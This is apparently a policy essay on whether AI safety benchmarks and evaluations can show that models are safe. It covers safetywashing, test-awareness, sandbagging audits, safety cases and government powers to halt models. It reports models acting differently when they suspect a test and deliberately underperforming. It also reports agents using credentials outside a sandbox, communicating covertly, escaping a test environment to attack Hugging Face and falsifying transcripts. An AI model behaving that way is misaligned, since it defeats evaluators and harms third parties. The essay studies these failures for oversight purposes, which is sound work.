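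The alternative is to leave out the refinement term and report the root mean square (RMS) calibration error, which is 0 for the modest model in this example and 0.09 for the overconfident one. Across chat models, Ren and colleagues found that accuracy on MMLU had a correlation of 95.5% with the Brier score and 20.1% with the RMS error. Across image models, the correlations were 98.5% and 15.2%.

The contrast holds up, though it depends more on the choice of questions than the paper's main text suggests. On PIQA, a benchmark of everyday physical reasoning, the correlation between RMS calibration error and capabilities was 47.9% for chat models, above the study's own limit for a low correlation. The Brier score is still useful for comparing calibration methods on a single model, since accuracy then stays about the same, but it is misleading when a company uses it to claim that this year's model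 is better calibrated than last year's.

### Differential safety progress

Ren and colleagues want researchers and companies to aim for differential safety progress, meaning technical work that improves a model's safety more than its other abilities. Engineers measure a computer's speed and security separately, so people don't mistake a faster computer for a more secure one. If the two measures were as hard to separate as measures of ability and safety are in AI, a manufacturer could present ordinary gains in speed as security research.

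Suppose that across existing models, a safety score rises by 3 points for each extra point of capabilities score. A company then releases a model that scores 2 points higher on capabilities and 10 points higher on safety. The ordinary trend accounts for 6 of the 10 safety points. The other 4 are differential progress, for which the company can fairly take credit.

Ren and colleagues describe three ways people present ordinary capability gains as safety progress. Research is called safety work because a safety team or a well-known safety researcher produced it. Companies report metrics that correlate with capabilities to look responsible, especially under public or regulatory pressure. Researchers describe capability work as safety work to win grants.

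"Safetywashing: Do AI Safety Benchmarks Actually Measure Safety Progress?" mainly recommends that anyone who proposes a safety benchmark publish its capabilities correlation. It also recommends that researchers design benchmarks that are less correlated with general capabilities, and that developers claim a safety improvement only if they have made differential progress. Because correlations shift as training methods change, it recommends that researchers repeat the measurements.

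The study gives a reason to doubt that a softer remedy, keeping the existing benchmarks and agreeing on how to use them, would work. BBQ, a benchmark of social bias, includes unambiguous questions that its designers meant only as a comparison for the ambiguous ones. The unambiguous questions have a capabilities correlation of 76.8%, but Google DeepMind reported results on them as a safety metric for its Gemma models.

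The same group later tried to follow its own advice on truthfulness. *The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) tests honesty alone by pressuring models to lie. Larger models knew more but were not more honest, and many frontier models that did well on truthfulness benchmarks lied readily. A separate benchmark was worth building because those models would have scored well on TruthfulQA.

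The companion post also uses the correlations to advise researchers on what to study. If a problem shrinks as models grow, ordinary commercial development will deal with it, so safety researchers should work on problems that persist. This advice makes sense for a researcher with a limited budget, but regulators have to protect people now, even from problems that larger models will solve in three years.

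### What the finding means for required evaluations

The finding does not show that mandatory evaluations are useless. The companion post distinguishes benchmarks that researchers try to improve on from "diagnostic" ones, which show whether a model has reached some level of capability and are not the focus of the analysis. Dangerous-capability evaluations are diagnostic, so a correlation with ability is not a defect in them.

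The Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP) uses multiple-choice questions on biology, chemistry and hacking to stand in for hazardous knowledge. Ren and colleagues reversed the score so that knowing less counts as safer, and its correlation with ability was between −81.1% and −87.5%. A developer can't improve this score by building a more capable model and would have to remove the hazardous knowledge instead. If a government required a minimum score on ETHICS, by contrast, the rule would mostly hold back small, weak models and let the strongest ones through.

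The weapons benchmark's biology score has a −87.5% correlation with general ability, about as strong as TruthfulQA's but in the opposite direction. A regulator could therefore guess the score fairly well from MMLU if the developer has not altered the model. The test is most useful when a developer says it has deleted dangerous knowledge, because the regulator can then check whether the score has fallen while general ability has not.

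A benchmark can correlate with general ability and still measure something that matters. If more expensive cars tended to stop in a shorter distance, a stopping test would correlate with price but still measure braking, and a regulator could sensibly require every car to pass it. Likewise, a medical chatbot that invents fewer drug doses is safer to use, even if it improved only because its developer made it larger. But the developer would be wrong to present this improvement as evidence that overall risk had fallen, since the larger model may also be more useful to someone planning an attack.

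The study gives some support to laws that use training compute to decide which developers to cover. It estimated training compute as six times the number of parameters times the number of training tokens (pieces of text). For a model with 70 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens, that is about 6 × 10²⁴ operations. Among base models, compute and capabilities score had a rank correlation of 96.5%. A compute threshold like California's is therefore a good proxy for ability among models of the same period.

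The European Commission can use benchmarks to help decide which general-purpose models pose systemic risk under the EU's AI Act, as Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues (2025) explain in *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* For that decision, the Commission wants a score that rises with general ability.

The study's age is a more serious limitation. Its chat models came out in 2024 or earlier, and all have downloadable weights. Ren and colleagues mostly left out closed models because they could not obtain the internal probabilities that some tests need. They calculated a capabilities score for GPT-4o, then one of OpenAI's best models, and it was clearly higher than all the others. The study therefore provides little direct evidence about the models that frontier laws were written for. The companion post also warns that correlations change. TruthfulQA seemed less tied to scale when models were weaker,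 and the post predicts that sycophancy will also become more tied to scale.

### Repeating the test on newer models

The closest thing to a replication is *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong and colleagues, 2026), which appeared in September 2026. Desai, Truong and colleagues ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks, 39 of them about safety, and dropped eight benchmarks that ranked models unreliably or barely distinguished them. They then applied a test from the social sciences. Under this test, benchmarks said to measure the same thing should rank models similarly, and more similarly than benchmarks said to measure different things.

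Many safety benchmarks failed this test. Rankings on benchmarks of ethics, bias, privacy and unsafe behaviour correlated more strongly with rankings on ability benchmarks than with each other. For privacy and unsafe behaviour the correlation was strongly negative, so more capable models did worse, which fits the earlier results on sycophancy and weapons knowledge. The patterns were similar for the 27 models released before October 2024 and the 26 released after it, which makes it less likely that the 2024 finding was a quirk of one generation of models.

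One question in the bias benchmark BBQ says that Maria and John often go to the gym together and asks who is strong. The right answer is that nobody can tell. A biased model might answer "John", but so might a model that reasons badly. Desai and colleagues found that accuracy on BBQ followed reasoning benchmarks more closely than other bias benchmarks, and that BBQ is often the only bias result companies report for a new commercial model. The practice is still common two years after Ren and colleagues criticised it.

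The repetition also raises doubts about the method. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) points out that principal component analysis assumes that the wording and answer format of each benchmark don't distort the scores. Desai and colleagues found that benchmarks with the same format tended to rank models alike, and that sharing a format had about twice the effect of sharing a subject. The capabilities score may therefore partly measure skill at a particular kind of test.

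In the 2024 study, the correlation between TruthfulQA scores and general ability depended on the version of the test. It was 81.2% on the multiple-choice version. When chat models wrote their own answers and a judge marked only whether they were true, it fell to 32.8%. It rose to 72.9% when the answers also had to be informative, which ruled out true but useless replies such as "I have no comment". Someone could therefore choose a version to support either the claim that truthfulness is a matter of general ability or the claim that it isn't.

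Refusal is the clearest case of a safety property that is separate from ability. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues, 2026) analysed the answers of up to 192 models to eight safety benchmarks. A single factor explained only 47% of the variation in the models' safety results, and a good description needed three factors: how strictly a model refuses, how truthful it is, and how it handles requests that are harmful only in context. This suggests that safety is much less unified than ability, for which the figure was 70.8%, though the comparison is rough because the methods differ.

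Models that did well on two leading tests of whether they refuse harmful requests tended to do badly on a test of whether they answer harmless requests that look suspicious, with correlations between −0.67 and −0.77. A model that refused everything would get full marks on the first two tests. A regulator who set a pass mark for refusals alone would encourage companies to make their models less useful without necessarily making them more careful.

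Some newer tests are designed to separate what a model chooses to do from what it can do. *PropensityBench* (2025) gives a model a task and two tools, a safe one and a dangerous one that the rules forbid. The safe tool always returns an error, and a series of messages puts growing pressure on the model to finish. Using the dangerous tool takes no skill, so the result reflects the model's choice.

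*HEARSAYBENCH* (2026), which tests how well models apply human rights to people's actual circumstances, covers much more recent models. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 0.71 points higher than Claude Sonnet 4.6 on capability but 0.09 points lower on avoiding harm. GPT-6.1-sol scored at least 0.54 points higher than every other model on capability, yet it was barely safer than Kimi K2.6, whose capability score was 1.06 points lower. These comparisons cover only a few models on one benchmark, but they are evidence against assuming that the next release will automatically be safer.

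### Agents and small samples

The benchmarks in the 2024 study mostly consist of questions, but companies now sell agents, which act through software. In *Safety, or Just Capability?*, Wang, Han and colleagues (2026) examined four benchmarks for agents. One is R-Judge, in which a model reads records of what agents did and judges whether each is unsafe. Its headline metric is F1, which combines the share of the model's "unsafe" verdicts that are correct with the share of unsafe records it finds.

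In R-Judge, 52.7% of the records are unsafe. A program that always answers "unsafe" finds all of them and is correct 52.7% of the time, so its F1 is 2 × 0.527 / 1.527, or 0.690. That beats five of the 21 models that gave usable answers, all of which were making real distinctions. This flaw in F1 is easy to fix by using balanced accuracy, which averages a model's success rates on safe and unsafe records. It gives the same program 0.5, the score expected from random guessing.

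As with calibration, the correlation between R-Judge scores and general ability depends on which metric is computed from the same dataset. Balanced accuracy had a correlation of 0.71 with MMLU, while the share of safe records that models correctly recognised had a correlation of only 0.16.

Wang and colleagues acknowledge that such correlations are fragile. With seven models, doing well on R-Judge seemed to go with doing badly on AgentHarm, a test of whether agents carry out harmful tasks, with a correlation of −0.64. With 18 models, the correlation was 0.02. When the researchers drew seven models at random from the 18, a quarter of the draws gave a correlation of at least 0.5, positive or negative. A company that compares its new model with six rivals could easily find a strong correlation by chance.

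They also compared ability with two kinds of bad behaviour in a larger group of about 40 models. More capable models were slightly more likely to blackmail people or leak information in fictional scenarios, and somewhat better at resisting jailbreaks, but neither link was strong. Models with similar ability often differed in safety depending on their developer. The study can't show why, since developers differ in many ways. The finding is still encouraging for supporters of required evaluations, because it suggests that safety tests can reveal differences between companies that ability tests would miss.

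### What benchmark scores leave out

A benchmark could be independent of a model's general ability and still be a poor guide to risk. Eriksson and colleagues, researchers at the European Commission's Joint Research Centre writing in a personal capacity, reviewed about 100 studies that criticise benchmarks. They found problems at every stage of benchmarking, including poor documentation of the data, developers gaming the results, and one-time tests that ignore how people use the systems. The review covers automated benchmarks but not evaluations in which people probe a model, so its criticisms apply most strongly to regulators who rely on benchmark scores alone.

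*How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) compared 210 safety benchmarks with practice in safety engineering. It found that 170 tested only for known risks with known triggers, such as fixed jailbreak prompts. Another 33 searched for new examples of known risks, and only two looked for risks that nobody had foreseen. Only 72 included a statement of which risks they did not cover. A good score on most of these benchmarks shows that a model avoids failures that someone has already thought of.

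The review also found that 166 of the benchmarks rely mainly or entirely on pass rates. An engineer assessing risk would want to know how likely a failure is in use and how bad it would be. Yu and colleagues suggest correcting for likelihood by multiplying the share of harmful requests that a model does not refuse by how often people make such requests. They applied this correction to Claude 3 Haiku, an older Anthropic model, using a public collection of real chatbot conversations.

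Two of the four results in their table don't follow from their formula. The published inputs give about 1.5 × 10⁻³ for violence and extremism, not 1.15 × 10⁻², and about 9 × 10⁻³ for sexual content, not 1.2 × 10⁻³. The table below uses the recalculated figures.

| Type of request | Refusal rate | Share of real conversations | Unrefused requests per million |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Self-harm | 97.8% | 0.05% | 11 |
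| Hate and toxicity | 95.1% | 0.14% | 69 |
| Violence and extremism | 80.6% | 0.79% | about 1,500 |
| Sexual content | 84.8% | 5.93% | about 9,000 |

The general point still holds after the correction. The model refuses sexual requests slightly more reliably than violent ones, but it would answer around six times as many sexual requests because users make them much more often. Ranking the two categories by refusal rate alone would put them in the wrong order.

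This correction isn't enough for catastrophic risks. Hardly anyone in ordinary chat logs asks for help with a pandemic virus, so the result would be close to zero however often the model agreed to help, even though one success could kill millions. The assessment would have to depend almost entirely on an estimate of severity. Only 36 of the 210 benchmarks distinguish between levels of harm, and only 14 give a principled reason for the levels they use.

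## Whether testing can show that a model is safe

Even if a government ignored benchmarks that merely track general ability and required careful tests for particular dangers, finding no danger would prove much less than finding one. OpenAI accepts this in its safety framework, which calls any one-time attempt to draw out a model's abilities "a lower bound, rather than a ceiling" on what may emerge in real use (quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, 2025).

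### What a clean result proves

When a test finds no failures, statisticians can calculate how much risk may remain. Suppose testers make 3,000 independent attempts to get forbidden help from a protected model, and the protections hold every time. If each attempt has a chance p of getting through, the chance that none does is (1 − p)³⁰⁰⁰, which falls to 5% when p is about 3/3,000, or 0.1%. The testers can therefore be 95% confident that the protections fail less than once in 1,000 attempts.

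A failure rate of 0.1% allows up to 10,000 failures in 10 million uses. A company might tolerate 10,000 rude answers from a chatbot, but nobody would accept that many people getting help with a pathogen. To lower the limit to one expected failure in 10 million uses, testers would need about 30 million trials without a failure.

The calculation also assumes that the trials are independent and resemble real use. Thirty prompts repeated 100 times each make 3,000 trials, but they provide little evidence about how the model responds to other prompts. If real attackers are more persistent than the testers, the failure rate in use could be far above 0.1%.

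A developer whose model fails a required evaluation can adjust the model and try again. A model that fails once in 1,000 uses has about a 5% chance of completing 3,000 trials without a failure. If 14 successive versions all have that failure rate, there is about a 51% chance that at least one of them passes. To account for this, a regulator would have to count every attempt, including any the developer made privately beforehand.

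### One good run and reliable behaviour

A model that gets something right once may get it wrong the next time. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) measured this with 544 prompts that most people would find easy, such as counting how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The prompts come in families of four closely related tasks.

Kelly and colleagues at Google gave the prompts to 18 models. The best five answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try. When they had to be right every time, over repeated runs and across a whole family of prompts, they averaged 85.8%, so they failed at least once in about one family in seven. Across all 18 models, the gap between a model's score for being right at least once and its score for being right every time ranged from 7.6 to 80.1 percentage points.

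These figures exaggerate how unreliable models are on ordinary easy questions, because the researchers built the families from questions that at least one model had got wrong. Also, 73% of the wrong answers came from misreading images, which has little to do with catastrophic risk. But the exam does show how much unreliability a single-try score can miss.

The measurement a regulator needs depends on the danger. A safeguard has to work every time, whereas a dangerous ability is a concern if the model can use it even occasionally. *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (2026) similarly distinguishes an agent's average performance from the best it can do with enough resources to get past incidental failures. Hundreds of automated tasks work well for measuring average performance. A few closely supervised tasks are better for measuring the best case, because people can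 step in when an agent gets stuck on something irrelevant, such as a website's check that its visitor is human.

### When testers fail to draw out an ability

Sometimes a low score comes from a fault in the test. *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (2026) reports that GPT-5.4 scored 0.3% on a cybersecurity benchmark because the test allowed it only five tokens of output. The service that ran the model required at least 16, so every request failed, and the 0.3% came from letters in the error messages that happened to match correct answers. With the limit raised to 16, the model scored 81.4%. A careful tester would be suspicious of a score as low as 0.3%, but would be much less likely to notice a fault that cut the score from 81% to 50%.

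Even without such faults, testers can stop too early. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), mostly at Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), gave six models far more compute than usual on five benchmarks. They also let the models submit repeated answers, and in half the runs they told the models whether each answer was correct. The table shows how much scores rose, on average, when the compute budget was raised from the usual published level to the new one.

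| Benchmark | Subject | Usual budget, in tokens | New budget | Average gain, in points |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Humanity's Last Exam | Expert knowledge | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| FrontierMath | Advanced mathematics | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| TerminalBench | Work on a computer's command line | Up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | Software engineering | Up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
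| HealthBench | Clinical reasoning | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

The two large gains are uncertain. Each has a margin of error almost as large as the gain, and the mathematics test used only 12 problems. The scoring was also generous, because on most of the benchmarks a model got full credit if any of its answers was right. That is fair for measuring hacking ability, since an attacker can see whether an attack worked, but less fair for medicine, where a patient can't tell which of several answers to trust.

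Hacking is also where the usual token budgets seem to mislead most. All ten models that AISI tested on short hacking tasks were still improving when the researchers stopped them at 50 million tokens. AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that models solved about 8% of these tasks only after using at least 10 million tokens. One longer exercise would take a human expert roughly 20 hours, and no model finished it on a budget of less than 30 million tokens.

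The number of tokens a model can use could decide whether it passes a legal test. AISI estimates the longest hacking task, in hours of skilled human work, that a model completes 80% of the time. For the best current models, the estimate is about 2 hours with a budget of 2.5 million tokens and about 14 hours with 50 million. If a law stopped development at 8 hours, the same model would pass with the smaller budget and fail with the larger one, and the law might not specify which to use. *Frontier Lag* (2026) describes a claim about a model's abilities as "really just a claim about a testing configuration" if it leaves out how the testers drew those abilities out.

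AISI's remedy is to keep raising the budget until further increases no longer help the model complete harder tasks. This is expensive, and a plateau only shows that one testing method has reached its limit, since better tools might raise the score again. But testers can at least reduce under-elicitation with money and effort. The next two problems are harder because the model itself affects the result.

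### Models that recognise a test

*EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) measured evaluation awareness by showing 12 models 746 transcripts, 413 from evaluations and 333 from real use, and asking them which were which. Each model's score, called AUROC, is the chance that it rates a randomly chosen test transcript as more test-like than a randomly chosen real one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect score is 1.

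The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and the newest model from each of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google scored highest among its company's models. Li and colleagues treat these scores as an upper limit because a model that can't spot a test when asked is unlikely to spot it unprompted. This reasoning depends on the model answering honestly, which nobody has yet found a way to check. The real transcripts also came from public collections and may differ from what any one company's users send.

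Recognising a test doesn't necessarily change what a model does. In *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability*, Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues (2026) studied 37 models with downloadable weights and found that 24 did better than chance at telling tests from real use. Some were only recognising the style of benchmark questions. The score of one of Google's Gemma models fell from 0.676 to 0.508, close to chance, once it could no longer rely on style.

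Nayan and colleagues also gave 35 models harmful requests with different framings. The models complied with 18.0% of the plain requests, compared with 13.2% when told that a grader would assess the response and 12.2% when told that the situation was real. Mentioning a grader therefore made the models look safer, but so did saying that the situation was real. Only one of 15 correlations among the study's measures of awareness and behaviour was statistically significant, so a regulator couldn't use one awareness score to correct a safety result.

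The problem has become more pressing in the most capable models. In June 2026 Anthropic reported that its model Mythos 5 showed significant awareness of being evaluated but did not always state it, so testers who read its reasoning would miss some of it. According to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026), the November versions voiced suspicion of being tested more often than any other recent Claude model.

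The same release included an encouraging result that is now hard to interpret. Anthropic ran more than 1,800 scenarios in a deliberately weakened sandbox, a closed environment meant to contain a model, and most of the tasks could be solved only by breaking out. Mythos 5 used files or credentials from outside the sandbox in 39% of scenarios, Mythos 5.1 in 21% and Mythos 5.2 in 3.1%. Better training may explain the whole drop, but a model that more often suspects it is being tested might also behave better in tests, and the percentages alone can't show how much of the improvement would carry over to real work.

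### Models that hold back on purpose

A model could also underperform on a test of dangerous abilities, which researchers call sandbagging. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) tested whether evaluators would notice. One team at AISI trained five models. Two held back on some tests, and the other three performed honestly but could have odd habits, such as double negatives, that might look suspicious. A second team had to work out which models were sandbagging.

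The second team had 160 person-hours to read transcripts, try different prompts and examine the models' internal activity. It classified one of the five models correctly. It missed one of the two that held back and wrongly flagged all three that did not. With another 80 person-hours and permission to retrain the models, it classified two correctly, fewer than the average of 2.5 expected from random guessing.

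Retraining was much better at restoring models' full performance than at identifying which models had been deliberately underperforming. When the team trained a model on a single correct answer to a question from the test, every model that had been underperforming showed its full ability. Some models that had not been underperforming also improved, so improvement didn't show which models had been. An evaluator who wants to know how dangerous a model is may not need to identify the underperforming ones, because it is enough to retrain every model and then score it.

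The result supports Hubinger's reliance on retraining for tests with clear right answers, but it is weaker evidence for open-ended work. Training on other tasks did not help, so evaluators would need a correct example of the dangerous task itself.

The experiment also differs from the case people worry about, in which a model chooses to underperform. The first team trained its models to underperform, so they had no plan of their own. A model that chose to do so might resist retraining or give itself away in its reasoning. All the models came from a single base model, and only one team tried to detect the underperformance. AISI said in its *Frontier AI Trends Report* that models could sometimes underperform when researchers prompted them to, but that it had no evidence at the time of their doing so unprompted.

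### Independent evidence and a look inside

The usual reply is that nobody should rely on one test. Suppose three methods would each miss a dangerous ability 10% of the time. If they miss it for unrelated reasons, all three will miss it in one case in 1,000. But if they all miss it in the same cases because the model recognises that it is being tested, using three methods is no better than using one.

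Anthropic combines monitoring during training, reviews of internal transcripts, outside testing and research on the model's internals. Combining methods helps most with errors that one method makes and another doesn't, such as the five-token limit. It helps less if several methods depend on the same records, such as the transcripts that some agents falsified during the Hugging Face attack. Records of real use are especially useful because nobody staged them, but they come too late to prevent the first accident.

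Researchers can also examine what goes on inside the model. Anthropic did this with Claude Sonnet 4.5, which openly showed awareness of being tested about 13% of the time. Transformer's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 knows when it’s being tested* reports that the company found and suppressed internal patterns representing ideas such as "fake or suspicious content". The model then mentioned being tested much less, and in some cases it misbehaved more. It still behaved at least as well as earlier Claude models, so its awareness explained only part of its improvement over them.

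That experiment addresses evaluation awareness because it gives some idea of how much a good result depends on the model detecting the test, even if the model's output doesn't mention one. But it can't show that researchers found all the relevant patterns, and it reveals little about how much a model could do with a bigger budget.

The tools also make mistakes. In the sandbagging experiment, detectors that read the models' internal activity correctly flagged one of the models that were holding back, but they also flagged honest models for their odd habits. Li and colleagues recommend using such tools alongside questioning a model, but note that they are unavailable for closed frontier models, so outside researchers usually can't use them on the most capable models. A regulator who wanted this evidence would have to get access to the model's internals or trust the developer's account.

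### Longer access for evaluators

Most of the practical remedies need time. An evaluator with a few days before a launch can't run many tasks at 50 million tokens each, retrain the model and repeat everything when better tools appear. Mowshowitz thought METR's testing of Mythos 5.2 was similarly limited, writing in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026) that METR seemed unable to run many tests and was relying on "what verges on anecdata". METR had also tested an early version that was better at AI research than the one Anthropic released.

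Continuing access would fix much of this. It would also help evaluators estimate the rate of rare failures, because each monitored use of a released model counts as a trial under real conditions. After 30 million uses without a failure, evaluators could be 95% confident that the rate was below one in 10 million, provided they would have noticed a failure and people kept using the model in the same way. This is a poor way to test for catastrophic failures, because any failure would happen during public use. Longer access also does not stop a model from recognising a test, and it still matters who grants evaluators access and who pays them.

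### Safety cases

A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use, with evidence for each step. Engineers who write one have to state the assumptions that a test score leaves out. If a developer cites a low rate of deception, for example, the case should also explain why the model would behave the same way outside the test. Li and colleagues want developers to report how easily models can tell that each evaluation is a test, so that safety cases can account for it.

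Anthropic does something similar for the risk that its models act against people's intentions. It divides its argument into numbered claims and, for each new model, describes what has changed since the last one. For Mythos 5.2, it said that the model's greater abilities had weakened some of the claims, but that its conclusions still had more support than they needed. Mowshowitz liked the format and mostly agreed with the verdict, but he feared that the company would dismiss each small change and keep repeating the argument after it was no longer believable.

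Mowshowitz also asked what results would have changed Anthropic's mind about the risks from biology and hacking. Scores had risen, but the company judged them too low to change its assessment and didn't say what scores would. He objected most strongly to its treatment of AI research, for which the policy does set a numerical threshold. Anthropic said that using the model internally did not double the pace of its AI progress. Days earlier, METR had estimated that AI was speeding up research inside the company about 1.9 times, and possibly as much as 3 times. That estimate was for a more advanced internal model, but Mowshowitz thought the two models were close enough that Anthropic couldn't rule out a doubling. He also noted that the company's own estimate of 1.88 times had a 95% range of 1.62 to 2.28, which includes a doubling.

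The day after the release, Anthropic said in an updated filing for its share sale that it had met the threshold. It based this claim on what it expected from future models rather than on what it had observed, as its policy allows. The episode shows how a safety case can make disagreements more precise, because the threshold was a number and an outsider could compare the company's claim with someone else's measurement. But a safety case adds no new evidence, so if all the tests behind it share a flaw, even a well-organised argument will have that flaw. Someone also still has to decide whether the argument is good enough.

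### Predicting the results in advance

In *Ban development of unpredictable powerful models?* (2023), Alex Turner, an AI safety researcher who writes as TurnTrout, proposed testing developers' understanding of a model instead of looking for dangers one by one. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next piece of text. For each attempt at the test, a government would supply new prompts, and the developers would have to predict those probabilities without running the model. They could use other AI systems to help only if they could predict those systems to the same standard. They would pass if their average error stayed below a fixed tolerance.

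Turner thought nobody could predict a model in such detail without understanding it, so the rule would give companies a commercial reason to do alignment research. A government could also let development resume after a pause once developers passed the test, instead of setting the pause's length in years. Unlike a list of dangerous-capability evaluations, the test wouldn't depend on anyone having guessed which danger to look for.

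One objection is that nobody could pass the test. Turner doubted that anyone could pass it for a two-layer model with 6.3 million parameters without a serious research effort, and frontier models are far larger. He replied that a long wait would be good, and that a government could start with a loose tolerance and tighten it.

One commenter objected that a powerful AI could imitate ordinary web text while it waited for a chance to pursue some other goal. Developers could predict its behavior well by predicting web text, but they would learn nothing about what it would do when the chance came. Turner believed that very precise predictions would reveal something about the model's inner workings, but he didn't know how much. Another commenter pointed out that developers could pass the test by correctly predicting that their model would cause harm. Turner agreed that the test measured predictability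 and that safety needed other tests.

In June 2023 he stopped presenting the test as sufficient for releasing a powerful model and called it one tool among several. He also wrote that governments should probably ban powerful models indefinitely. In March 2024 he withdrew his endorsement of the test altogether because he no longer believed in deceptive alignment, the idea that a model might behave well in training to pursue different goals later. His reason concerned the threat, so it leaves open whether the test would work if the threat is real.

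In *Evaluating Predictions of Model Behaviour*, a post for the research organisation Centre for the Governance of AI, Chan suggests a much easier approach, in which developers and evaluators try to predict the results of ordinary evaluations before running them. A bad prediction would show that they understood the model less well than they thought.

A regulator could easily require developers to file, before each evaluation, the score they expect and the score that would make them withhold the model. This would answer Mowshowitz's question about what would change a company's mind, and the company couldn't change that threshold after seeing the result. But if a model behaves differently when it recognises a test, its developer could predict the score perfectly and still be wrong about how the model behaves in use.

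## Who can stop a model that fails its evaluation

Even if developers filed in advance the score at which they would withhold a model, someone would still have to act on it. In the United States, that decision usually belongs to the developer. In June 2026 the federal government used export controls to force a company to withdraw two frontier models. Members of Congress and Anthropic have since proposed a power designed specifically for stopping models. Their proposals differ on how much danger officials must show, whom they have to convince, and whether the power covers models that a company uses only internally.

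### What companies have done with worrying results

Safety frameworks began as promises to stop, but Anthropic dropped its promise to pause unilaterally in the third version of its scaling policy, from February 2026. The change already matters because the company said in November that it had met the policy's threshold for AI research.

OpenAI had several warnings before the Hugging Face attack. According to its technical report, agents in its test environment were using an internal server for software packages to communicate with one another in May. In early July, agents compromised that server and caused an outage. The same month, they used a separate flaw in the server's software to escape the test environment and attack Hugging Face. OpenAI may not have understood the May messages at the time, but the outage was a visible warning, and the tests continued.

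Hugging Face, the victim, disclosed the attack without naming the intruder, and OpenAI confirmed days later that its own models were responsible, according to iTnews' *OpenAI models running benchmark breached AI platform Hugging Face*. The models had apparently been looking for the answers to the test. OpenAI's report states that the guardrails on its released products would have recognised the activity as unsafe. The company therefore had weaker safeguards on a stronger model in its own laboratory than on the models its customers used.

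OpenAI has since paused some of its work twice. In August it announced a two-week pause of some reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good results, as Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules*. From 20 September to 1 October it paused training and evaluation of its most capable models after a research model gained limited internet access, according to its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026). No American regulator had the authority to order either pause or decide when it should end.

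Amodei announced on 30 November that Anthropic had moved the initial training of its next model from November to January, to improve the model's alignment and the security around its weights. *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026) quotes him as saying that no incident, or credible concern about one, had caused the delay. The delay is therefore little evidence of what Anthropic would do after a bad test result, though Amodei said the company would extend it if it wasn't satisfied with its progress by January.

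Dario Amodei called Anthropic's six-week delay "substantial" because American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Lifland (2026) of the AI Futures Project disagreed. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, he estimated that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, though he thought the model's estimate was slightly too low. The effect is small because Anthropic is delaying one training run while its research continues, and the run can use whatever the researchers learn before it starts in January.

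Anthropic has also adopted an experimental 14-day wait before it uses each new frontier model for research on future models. Amodei would like the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days. Lifland estimated the effect of both waits, as did Gould and Bostock (2026) in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (ASI is artificial superintelligence).

| Measure | Lifland: full automation of AI research | Lifland: automation of nearly all white-collar work | Gould and Bostock: superintelligence |
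| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 14-day wait for every new model | About 2 weeks later | About 4 weeks later | 37 days later |
| 60-day wait (Lifland: 60 to 90 days) | About 2 months later | 3.5 to 5 months later | 126 days later |

The two sets of estimates agree fairly well, but both come from the AI Futures Project's model of AI progress, so they don't confirm each other. Lifland stressed that his figures are medians of wide distributions. Gould and Bostock explained that a wait has a limited effect because researchers keep working with the best model already in use, which is only slightly less capable than the new one.

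These estimates measure lost time, but Anthropic said it wanted the six weeks for safety work. Two or three days of delay could still be worthwhile if the company used the six weeks to fix a serious weakness, though outsiders can't yet tell whether it did.

WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports that Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day it announced the delay. This is weak evidence that a company can afford a short pause even if its rivals don't stop, because it covers only one day and Amodei published a long essay on regulation at the same time.

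### The June suspension

On 12 June 2026, Anthropic received a US government directive to suspend all access to its models Fable 5 and Mythos 5 by foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the company had to disable both models for every customer to comply. The directive cited national security but gave no specifics. Anthropic understood that officials believed they had learned of a way to bypass protections.

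On 26 June the government let some "trusted" American organisations use Mythos 5, and on 30 June it lifted the controls on both models. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said his department had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve Fable 5", according to CNA's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models*. The Indian Express' *Anthropic set to restore Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026), citing Lutnick's letter, reported that Anthropic agreed in return to look for and address security risks in the models, work with the government on protocols for future releases, and report malicious activity.

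The episode shows that the government can take a frontier model off the market within hours, and that doing so without a procedure is dangerous. Nobody outside the government knew what result would have avoided the order or what Anthropic had to show to get it lifted. OpenAI then limited the launch of GPT-5.6 to a small group of vetted partners at the government's request. Altman accepted the need for extensive testing but objected to "the government picking the customers".

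Export controls are also poorly suited to stopping a model that fails its evaluation. They restrict who may access a technology, and the June order stopped the models entirely only because Anthropic couldn't separate foreign users from American ones quickly enough. The law firm Greenberg Traurig, in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026), advised developers to consider whether they need controls based on users' nationality. If companies build such controls, a similar order could leave a dangerous model available to Americans in the United States.

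### The FRONTIER Act

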